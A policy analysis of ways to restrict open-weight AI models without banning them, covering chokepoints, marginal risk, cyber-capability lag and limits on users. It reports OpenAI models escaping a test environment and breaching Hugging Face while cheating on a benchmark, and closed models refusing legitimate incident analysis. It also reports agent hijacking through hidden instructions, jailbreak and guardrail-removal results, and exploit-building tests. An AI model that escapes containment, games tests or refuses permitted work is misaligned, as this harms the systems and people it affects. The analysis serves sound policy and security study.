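# Controls on open-weight AI models short of a ban: limits on users, contributors, capability and guardrail removal

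## What open-weight models are and where a rule can reach them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so users can reach the model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host.

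The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at any one moment. The file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That would fit on a portable drive, but Dell lists K3 for a data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips. Other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). This difference matters when drafting a rule because few people can run a model like K3 without renting servers from a company, whereas a small model can run unseen on a laptop.

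An open-weight release may omit the training data or code, and its licence may carry conditions that open-source licences do not allow. K3's licence has such conditions. News reports often use "open source" loosely for open-weight models, but Willison credits Moonshot with calling K3 only "open weight".

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. A law firm might fine-tune a general model to draft contracts in its house style. This costs far less than the original training because the model has already learned most of what it needs. The result is called a derivative. Derivatives also include models made by merging several sets of weights or by compressing one set to run on smaller hardware. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. It needs no access to the weights, so it also works on closed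 models. A rule that relies on comparing weights to trace derivatives would miss a distilled copy.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. People download that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known repository (a site that offers weights for download). If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have withdrawn the file and published a better one, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

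A downloaded copy of an open-weight model runs without contacting its developer, and a corrected version replaces it only if the holder installs one. Makers of open-source software face the same limit. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, describes how its security team keeps a reported flaw private until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade. That works because site owners want the fix, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

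Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, even though nothing reliable stops existing copies from circulating. A government that acts after release can therefore make a model harder to find, but it cannot restore the developer's sole possession of it.

### Guardrails in the weights and filters around them

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some guardrails are in the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Others are software around the model, such as a filter that checks incoming requests or outgoing answers. A company that offers a model as a service can also check its customers' identities and close the accounts of those who misuse it.

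Moonshot encountered some of these measures when it tested its rivals' closed models on an in-house set of 80 coding tasks, some related to cybersecurity. Ten tasks triggered the "cyber guard" on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and the service fell back to another model on 13 more.

Someone who downloads weights gets no such filter unless they choose to run one. Developers can publish a filter alongside the model, which Casper and colleagues think can be valuable, but anyone who has the weights can switch it off with no effort. Guardrails in the weights are included in the download, but fine-tuning can remove them, and it has weakened them even when the fine-tuner had no harmful aim. Casper and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuner with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious.

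A host, meaning a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it, can add filters back. Those filters apply to all of its customers, as they would with a closed model. A business that buys access to K3 from a host that filters and a hobbyist who runs a private copy therefore use the same weights under different guardrails. A rule requiring guardrails to "stay in place" has to specify which ones.

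### Following Kimi K3 from the laboratory to the user

Moonshot is a Chinese company, so only China's government had direct authority over K3's training. It could have told Moonshot what data to leave out, which tests to run or whom to employ. Other governments could regulate what Moonshot buys from abroad, such as chips, but not the training run itself.

Moonshot released K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. For the eleven days in between, only Moonshot had the weights. A rule that requires testing before weights are published, or forbids publishing the weights of models above some level of ability, has to apply to the developer during that interval or earlier.

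The weights then went to Hugging Face. That company is subject to US law, which could require it to remove a file, check who downloads it or show where it came from. Buytaert lists access restrictions, security checks on uploaded files and information about a model's origin among the things a repository controls. But K3's model card also links to ModelScope, a Chinese repository, and users who download from there don't go through Hugging Face.

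On the day the weights appeared, seven hosts were already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most at the same price as Moonshot. Hosts are well suited to regulation because they bill their customers and need a great deal of hardware to run a model of this size. Businesses also have reasons to use hosts, which may offer contractual protection, support and established security controls, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). Moonshot already regulates the larger hosts by contract. The K3 licence requires any company that sells access to models, and that together with its affiliates takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3.

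*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that a US ban would be enforceable because anyone who wanted an outlawed model would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the ban could reach all of those. It identifies the real enforcement problem as facilities, companies and customers outside US jurisdiction. The argument is good for a model as large as K3. It is weaker for models that run on a laptop, and it does not address copies that people downloaded before the ban.

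Fine-tuners are harder to find. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Some fine-tuners are companies, and others are individuals known only by a username. A rule can reach them when they upload a derivative, because the repository's operator can see it, but a fine-tuner who keeps the derivative private goes unnoticed. For the purposes of regulation, fine-tuners are contributors, a term that covers anyone who makes, alters or uploads a model or its components, from the original laboratory to a volunteer.

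The business that builds a product on the model is easy to identify and has a lot to lose. Anysphere, the San Francisco startup behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing a product on an open model from Moonshot, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Such a business decides what data and tools the model can access, which actions need a person's approval and what the system logs. Governments can set conditions on those choices through procurement, liability or industry-specific rules. They may first have to find out which weights the product uses, since a customer cannot easily tell.

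The user is at the end of the chain. The law can punish anyone who uses a model to commit a crime, whether they rented it or ran it themselves. Only those who rent can be stopped beforehand, because the company that runs the model for them can check their identity, watch for misuse and cut them off.

A chokepoint is a step where a rule can be enforced on a few identifiable parties. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For K3, the parties at these chokepoints were Moonshot before July 27 and the repositories, hosts and larger businesses afterwards.

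Buytaert would divide duties along the whole chain according to what each party controls. Developers would answer for testing and release, distributors for provenance and file integrity, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need a licence and a bar can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk. The comparison holds best within one country. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification in different jurisdictions. This makes it hard to establish who caused a harm, and harder still to hold them responsible.

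### A ban and four controls short of one

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. On the first question, K3's route suggests that a ban would have to forbid domestic developers from publishing weights, and also forbid domestic repositories, hosts and users from handling weights that developers abroad have published. A US ban that applied only to domestic developers would not have affected K3.

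The four controls in the table forbid less than that. Each leaves some open release and some use lawful.

| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it binds | At which step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Publishing, hosting or using open weights at all | Developers, repositories, hosts, businesses, users | Release and every later step |
| Limit on users | Access or use by certain people, organisations or countries | Repositories, hosts, businesses, users | Download, hosting, use |
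| Limit on contributors | Models or components from certain makers | Developers, fine-tuners, repositories, businesses that adopt models | Training, upload, adoption |
| Capability threshold | Open release of models above a set level of ability | Developers | Between training and release |
| Guardrail requirement | Release without guardrails, or their removal | Developers, fine-tuners, repositories, hosts | Release, fine-tuning, hosting |

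Capability is difficult to measure, so some rules use a compute threshold instead of a capability threshold, with the number of training operations (FLOP) as a proxy for capability. Whichever control a government chooses, it will have to consider marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already allow.

The line between the first row of the table and the others is less firm than it looks. A government could require a licence to download open weights and grant almost none, or demand guardrails that no developer knows how to build. Either would be a de facto ban, a rule that permits the release and use of open weights but leaves no practical way to do either. According to *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), a source inside the US government told Axios that measures then under discussion against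 Chinese models were not outright bans but would still have a chilling effect on the models and on the US companies that rely on them.

### From the NTIA report to the open letter

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, reported on "dual-use foundation models" (large general models that could also serve dangerous ends) with widely available weights. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered three options: restrict the weights; monitor the models and build the capacity to respond; or accept and even promote openness.

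NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes restriction as a possible ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that want access, or government review before release. It also includes staged release, in which the developer gradually widens access while watching for harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. NTIA noted that restriction could make biological weapons harder to develop and deny rival countries a base to build on. It also noted that restriction would hinder outside research, including safety research, and might drive talent and money abroad. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers publishing weights.

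Monitoring would give officials more time and allow a narrower response, but it would require a large investment in government staff and place new burdens on small companies. Promotion would spread access furthest but leave officials less able to understand the risks as they developed. NTIA chose monitoring. It advised against restricting weights "at this time" but wanted to keep the option of restricting certain classes of model in the future.

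Two of NTIA's cautions have held up. It pointed out that people were already making child sexual abuse imagery with image models far smaller than the ten-billion-parameter minimum in its definition of a dual-use model, so a restriction on large models would have missed that harm. It also warned that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not also restrict them. That was hypothetical in 2024, but by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, as Hedlin reports, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were only months behind closed ones in cyber capability.

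Kimi K3 renewed discussion of restrictions. By Moonshot's own figures, it scored 67.5 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, against 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed Fable 5 by ten points without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It was also much cheaper. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the release rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

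The same month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Closed commercial models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs, so the company used open models that it could run itself, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). At least one of them was Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

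On Friday, July 24, three days before the K3 weights became available, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. A later version, which Microsoft published under the same title, lists about 270 signatories, including Amazon. Anthropic is not listed, although its chief executive wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban.

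The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and protect customers from dependence on a single supplier. They concede the main security concern, that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They ask lawmakers to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want targeted legal remedies for its unlawful use.

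Axios found that firms' positions largely followed how they make money, and Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. These interests do not refute the argument about defenders. The Hugging Face episode supports that argument, but one incident cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The list of names includes the main American repository, hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, the large cloud companies, and makers of software for fine-tuning models or running them at home. Most of the controls in the table would fall on these parties.

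The letter leaves room for some of those controls. It rejects prohibition, "sweeping" limits on distillation and premature restrictions, but accepts protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". It gives no test for when a restriction would stop being premature. It also does not mention China or Moonshot, although Chinese models had prompted the debate.

The administration backed away from sanctions and trade bans for the time being after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers before release. The framework's text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and officials were still negotiating the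 use of Chinese models separately.

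## Deciding which harm the control should prevent

In the week before Moonshot published K3's weights, the US government was pursuing two separate concerns about the model. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of covertly copying American models, and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions, as Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Meanwhile, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing how well K3 could hack. They published the results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

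Sanctions might punish Moonshot for copying, but they would not take K3 away from a criminal who had downloaded it. A filter that blocks hacking requests would not prevent copying. Anyone drafting a control therefore has to decide which harm it should prevent, then find a step at which someone can stop it.

### Misuse by individuals

Testers have measured cyberattacks more closely than other kinds of misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, giving access only to selected security partners. The security firm Irregular later ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese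 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The developer can keep attackers from misusing a model by not publishing its weights. After release, hosting companies can refuse to serve attackers, but they cannot monitor copies that people run privately. A limit on Chinese contributors would not stop attackers from using American open models, and a limit on users would work only if attackers identified themselves.

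A model helps a biological attacker by giving advice. The attacker still has to obtain and handle the organism, so a government can also act on laboratories and suppliers. The news site DIGIT reports that AISI has found AI systems help non-experts succeed at lab work they previously couldn't do. That finding covers AI in general and doesn't show how much published weights add. Developers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data or keep the weights private. Rules for hosts help less, because an attacker may need only a few answers from a private copy.

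Generating sexual abuse imagery requires little capability, so a capability threshold would miss the small image models that NTIA warned about. A guardrail requirement for new models would not affect those already released. Repositories can remove derivatives built to produce such imagery, hosts can filter requests, and police can pursue the people who make the images.

### Gains to rival states

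A government may fear that a rival country's army will use models published by domestic companies. It can prevent this only before release. The rival can download the weights through an intermediary and has the staff to remove guardrails, so neither a limit on users nor a guardrail requirement would stop it for long.

How much a rival gains from an open model depends on the models it already has. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leading open models on December 3 and found that the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. China's army would gain little from downloading Ergo when it can download a stronger Chinese model.

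The opposite concern is that Chinese companies gain influence when foreigners build on their models. According to Uren, Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, has said that the company needs to be open for people to use its models. A government can address this concern when businesses choose a model, through procurement rules or support for domestic alternatives. A capability threshold for domestic developers would make the problem worse by removing some of those alternatives. China may also limit its own influence. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models.

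### Flaws and bias in foreign models

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. One test concerned agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a message or a web page. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

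CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking result matters most to a business that gives an agent access to its email or files, while the jailbreaking result matters to one that offers the model to the public. The jailbreaking result matters less when an attacker has the weights, because the attacker can remove the refusals anyway. None of these results indicates that DeepSeek planted a flaw.

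Businesses can deal with these flaws by testing a model when they adopt it and restricting which tools it can use. A capability threshold would not help, because the DeepSeek models were less capable than the American ones but easier to hijack. Guardrails against harmful requests do not correct a political slant. Fine-tuning can remove some of it. A Stanford analysis cited in OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* found that censorship guardrails are often easy to remove, though deeper biases may remain.

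A limit on Chinese contributors would address these flaws, but the evidence for one is weaker than the test results make it seem. The models CAISI tested for hijacking are now old, and its later evaluations covered other subjects. Its November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered cyber, software, science and mathematics, and its spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. The 2025 hijacking figures therefore can't be assumed to apply to current Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the 2025 results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which goes further than test scores for three models can support. A rule requiring hijacking tests for any model used in sensitive work would also catch the same flaw in American models.

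### Dependence and copying

Distillation copies a closed model while it is in service, before the copier has any weights to publish. The closed model's developer can look for suspicious accounts and shut them down. Capability thresholds, guardrail requirements and limits on who downloads the finished model all come too late to prevent the copying. Sanctions on a contributor could deter the next attempt, but how much copying contributed to K3 is disputed. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

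If a developer withdraws a closed model or goes bankrupt, businesses that depend on the model can lose access immediately. Businesses that depend on an open-weight model can keep running their copies, though they may have to look elsewhere for the next version. Procurement rules that require a second supplier would help in both cases, but capability thresholds and guardrails would not.

Closed developers also object to open models on commercial grounds. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. Cheaper competition hurts closed developers but benefits their customers. Uren cites an Axios report in which a source described as close to the Trump administration said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three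 to five months. A government may decide to protect its laboratories' revenue, but it should defend that as industrial policy and not present it as a measure against hackers.

### Working out marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm expected if a developer publishes a model minus the harm expected if it does not. To estimate it, a regulator needs to establish what attackers could already do, what the model adds, what defenders can do in response and how much harm remains.

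One example comes mostly from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the updates reach users. In that interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can read the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version.

Before GLM-5.3, attackers could exploit the patch gap, but they needed either considerable time and expertise or special access to a closed model that was good at hacking. Guardrails made the closed models on general sale harder to misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Earlier open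 models were probably not good enough at hacking to exploit the gap. According to UK AISI and CAISI, in July K3 failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average. K3 might still have succeeded on Firefox, which may be an easier target than Chrome.

**Added ability.** In tests by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer without a click. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only the information available when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Each version cost about $1,000 to attack, but the team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building an offline test environment, so the first attacker to try this might pay well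 over $1,000. The team described the task as a security exercise, and no provider refused it.

**Defences.** Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though the team spent about $100,000 on them. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in its October 27 release. Both browsers now get weekly updates, and their makers could keep fixes private until release.

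Publishing GLM-5.3 added risk in September, and Mozilla's fix has since removed part of it. An attacker now needs a new second flaw and a victim who visits the page before updating. A successful attack could still steal files and passwords from some of Firefox's 200 million users. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will favour attackers or defenders overall, and nobody can estimate the harm without knowing how many attackers would try.

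Keeping the weights private would have prevented this risk, and better monitoring by hosts would have prevented the part that comes from customers who rent the model. Restricting GLM-5.3 today would achieve less, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and early benchmark results suggested that it might be better at this kind of work. Browser makers can reduce the harm whichever model an attacker uses by shortening the patch gap.

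A regulator who measures marginal risk only against the previous release could approve a series of models that each add a little risk but together add a lot. Comparing each new model with the open models available on a fixed date would avoid this.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models usually acquire a dangerous ability first. The delay before an open model matches them is the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the delay for cyber abilities at four to seven months.

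AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran models ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. In earlier internal tests, AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models.

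AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated network also has no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might not succeed against a well-protected company. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

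K3 then reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Other estimates differ because they measure different things. CAISI used some benchmarks that are not public. The research group Epoch AI has separate estimates for general ability (*Open-weight models*) and hacking (Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mozilla compared the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka took each open model's score on a general index and looked up when a closed model had first reached it.

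| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
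| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 177 days |

Open models tend to look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones. DeepSeek's chosen tests placed V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI found that it was eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests.

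A rule about hacking should use the hacking estimates, since the three-month figure for general ability would exaggerate the urgency. Any fixed number will go out of date. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind a month later because no stronger open model had appeared. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the best private and open models could be longer.

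### What defenders gain from open weights

The same subtraction gives a published model's benefit to defenders, which is what they can do with it minus what they could have done without it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test because the company tried closed models first.

After escaping their test environment, the OpenAI models got into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its servers. They collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Uren notes that OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI had not published these models' weights, so no control on open-weight models would have prevented the attack.

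After the attack, Hugging Face's security team sent a log of more than 17,000 events to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. Because the log contained real attack commands, the providers' guardrails could not distinguish the investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to help reconstruct the sequence of events, find which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and no credentials or attack data left the company.

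The benefit was therefore days of work saved during an emergency, plus confidentiality. Closed providers could save some of that time by not blocking verified investigators. OpenMined argues for this and promotes its own technology for checking where logs come from. But sending the logs to an outside provider would still mean sharing sensitive data. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

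This benefit came from GLM-5.2, which a ban on Chinese models would have removed. A capability threshold set between GLM-5.2 and the more dangerous GLM-5.3 would have left it available.

Defenders also gain from closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Many other benefits of open weights are unrelated to security. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A threshold aimed at the most capable models would not affect these farmers, but a requirement to verify every user's identity might.

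### Acting before or after the first serious incident

A government could restrict dangerous open models now or wait until one causes serious harm. The blogger Scott Alexander argues for waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten a month after the open letter. He doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run but opposes putting political effort into a ban now.

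Alexander argues that the public resists making sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demands drastic action once one has begun. Campaigning early is therefore worth the effort only where waiting for the first incident would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of hacking. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would respond long before the internet collapsed. Defenders might also cope, in which case society would keep the freedom that comes from owning an AI outright.

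He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, with less confidence. Most attempts fail, and the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so he expects a small attack to provoke a ban before a catastrophic one becomes possible.

Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument to his position is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI might go from doubling an attack's death toll to multiplying it a thousandfold without anyone attempting an attack in between. To use invented numbers, if that change takes six months and attempts come at random, once a year on average, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. With ten attempts a year, it falls below 1%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more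 frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would be enough to alarm the public.

His reply does not address the copies already in circulation, which a ban after the first attack could not recall. This problem is less serious for hacking, because software makers can fix the flaws that an old model can exploit. People's vulnerability to a disease has no comparable fix. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

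Because open models lag behind closed ones, a government can act on a warning without waiting for people to be harmed. If testers find a dangerous biological ability in a closed model, open models may have it a few months later. That is little time to pass a law, so a legislature that wants to use the warning would have to establish in advance a power to restrict release and specify which test result triggers that power.

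## Limiting who may use a model

A limit on users leaves a model available but tries to keep it from certain people, companies or countries. This makes some sense because the danger depends partly on who has the model. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that when Anthropic raised the alarm over its closed model Mythos, the worrying results came from skilled security staff with a leading laboratory's computing power. A criminal with the same model might have neither the skill nor the computing power.

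Limiting who may use a model is difficult because users are hard to tell apart. A host can keep checking its customers, but a developer that publishes weights can check only once, at the download, and has no contact with people who copy the file from the first recipient. Developers and governments have six tools for limiting users, from lightest to heaviest: licence terms, gated downloads, security warnings, procurement rules, liability for hosts and export rules.

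### Licence terms

Most open-weight models come with a licence that sets out what the recipient may do with the weights. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in 2024, gives people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the versions that can read images. Meta's acceptable-use policy also forbids anyone from using the models for military work.

Nobody verifies these things when a user clicks to accept the terms. To enforce them, the developer has to discover a breach and then threaten or sue. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised, but it had no means of taking the model back. The breach became known because the researchers had published a paper about their work. It would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise, so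 known breaches are weak evidence of how many users comply.

Llama's licence lets recipients share the weights if they include a copy of the licence. The terms then bind the second recipient too, but Meta has no way of knowing that this person exists.

Licence terms about money are easier to enforce. Moonshot requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to Kimi K3, and Webster reports that Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue when it released the weights of its Qwen 3.8 "Max" models. Hosts advertise the models they sell, have assets worth suing for and want good relations with the developer when the next model comes out. A government that wants to use licences to exclude someone will therefore get most from terms aimed at hosts, though such terms will do little against a hacker with a private copy.

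### Downloads gated by identity

A gated download requires people to identify themselves before they can get the file. Hugging Face lets developers gate a model. Applicants share a username and email address, and the developer approves requests automatically or one at a time. An email address is weak evidence of who someone is, so a stricter gate might ask for a passport or proof of employment at a university.

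Meta approved applicants case by case when it released its first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests. Meta also required users to request access to later Llama models, but other users have reposted some of them on Hugging Face without that requirement, which the licence allows.

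The chance of a leak rises sharply with the number of recipients. As a made-up example, suppose each approved recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, independently of the others. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. With 1,000 recipients, it is about 63%. A single leak defeats the restriction, so careful checks on each applicant cannot make up for approving many of them.

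Limiting access is therefore most useful for a short time and a small group. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. The partners could look for flaws in their own software during that time, and a leak would only have cut short their head start.

Identity checks stay effective for longer when the developer keeps the weights. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that institutions in about 15 countries got access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for finding security flaws. Any of those institutions could have misused its access or shared the model's answers, but none had a copy of the weights to pass on, and Anthropic could have revoked its access.

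### Security warnings

A security agency can advise companies against using a model without banning it. In 2025, the US National Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director considered issuing an advisory on threats from Chinese AI laboratories. A source told Axios that the advisory would in practice have discouraged American companies from using the laboratories' technology.

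A warning requires no checks on users, and it applies no matter who shares the model file. It works on people who would be held accountable for ignoring it, such as a bank's head of security. Warnings therefore suit the risk that a foreign model has a flaw its adopter doesn't know about, but not the risk of misuse, since a hacker looking for a model that complies with harmful requests might use the warning to find one.

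There is little evidence of how companies respond to official warnings about a model. CAISI's unfavourable comparison of DeepSeek with American models in September 2025, and the Commerce Secretary's comments on it, came close to such a warning. Chinese open-weight models nevertheless rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to an article in Lawfare. OpenRouter's users choose freely among many models, often on price, so these figures don't show whether American banks and hospitals avoided Chinese models. An agency could survey regulated companies before and after issuing a warning to find out.

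The agency should also state which version it tested and when, because a general warning about "Chinese AI" would have no obvious end date.

### Government devices and procurement

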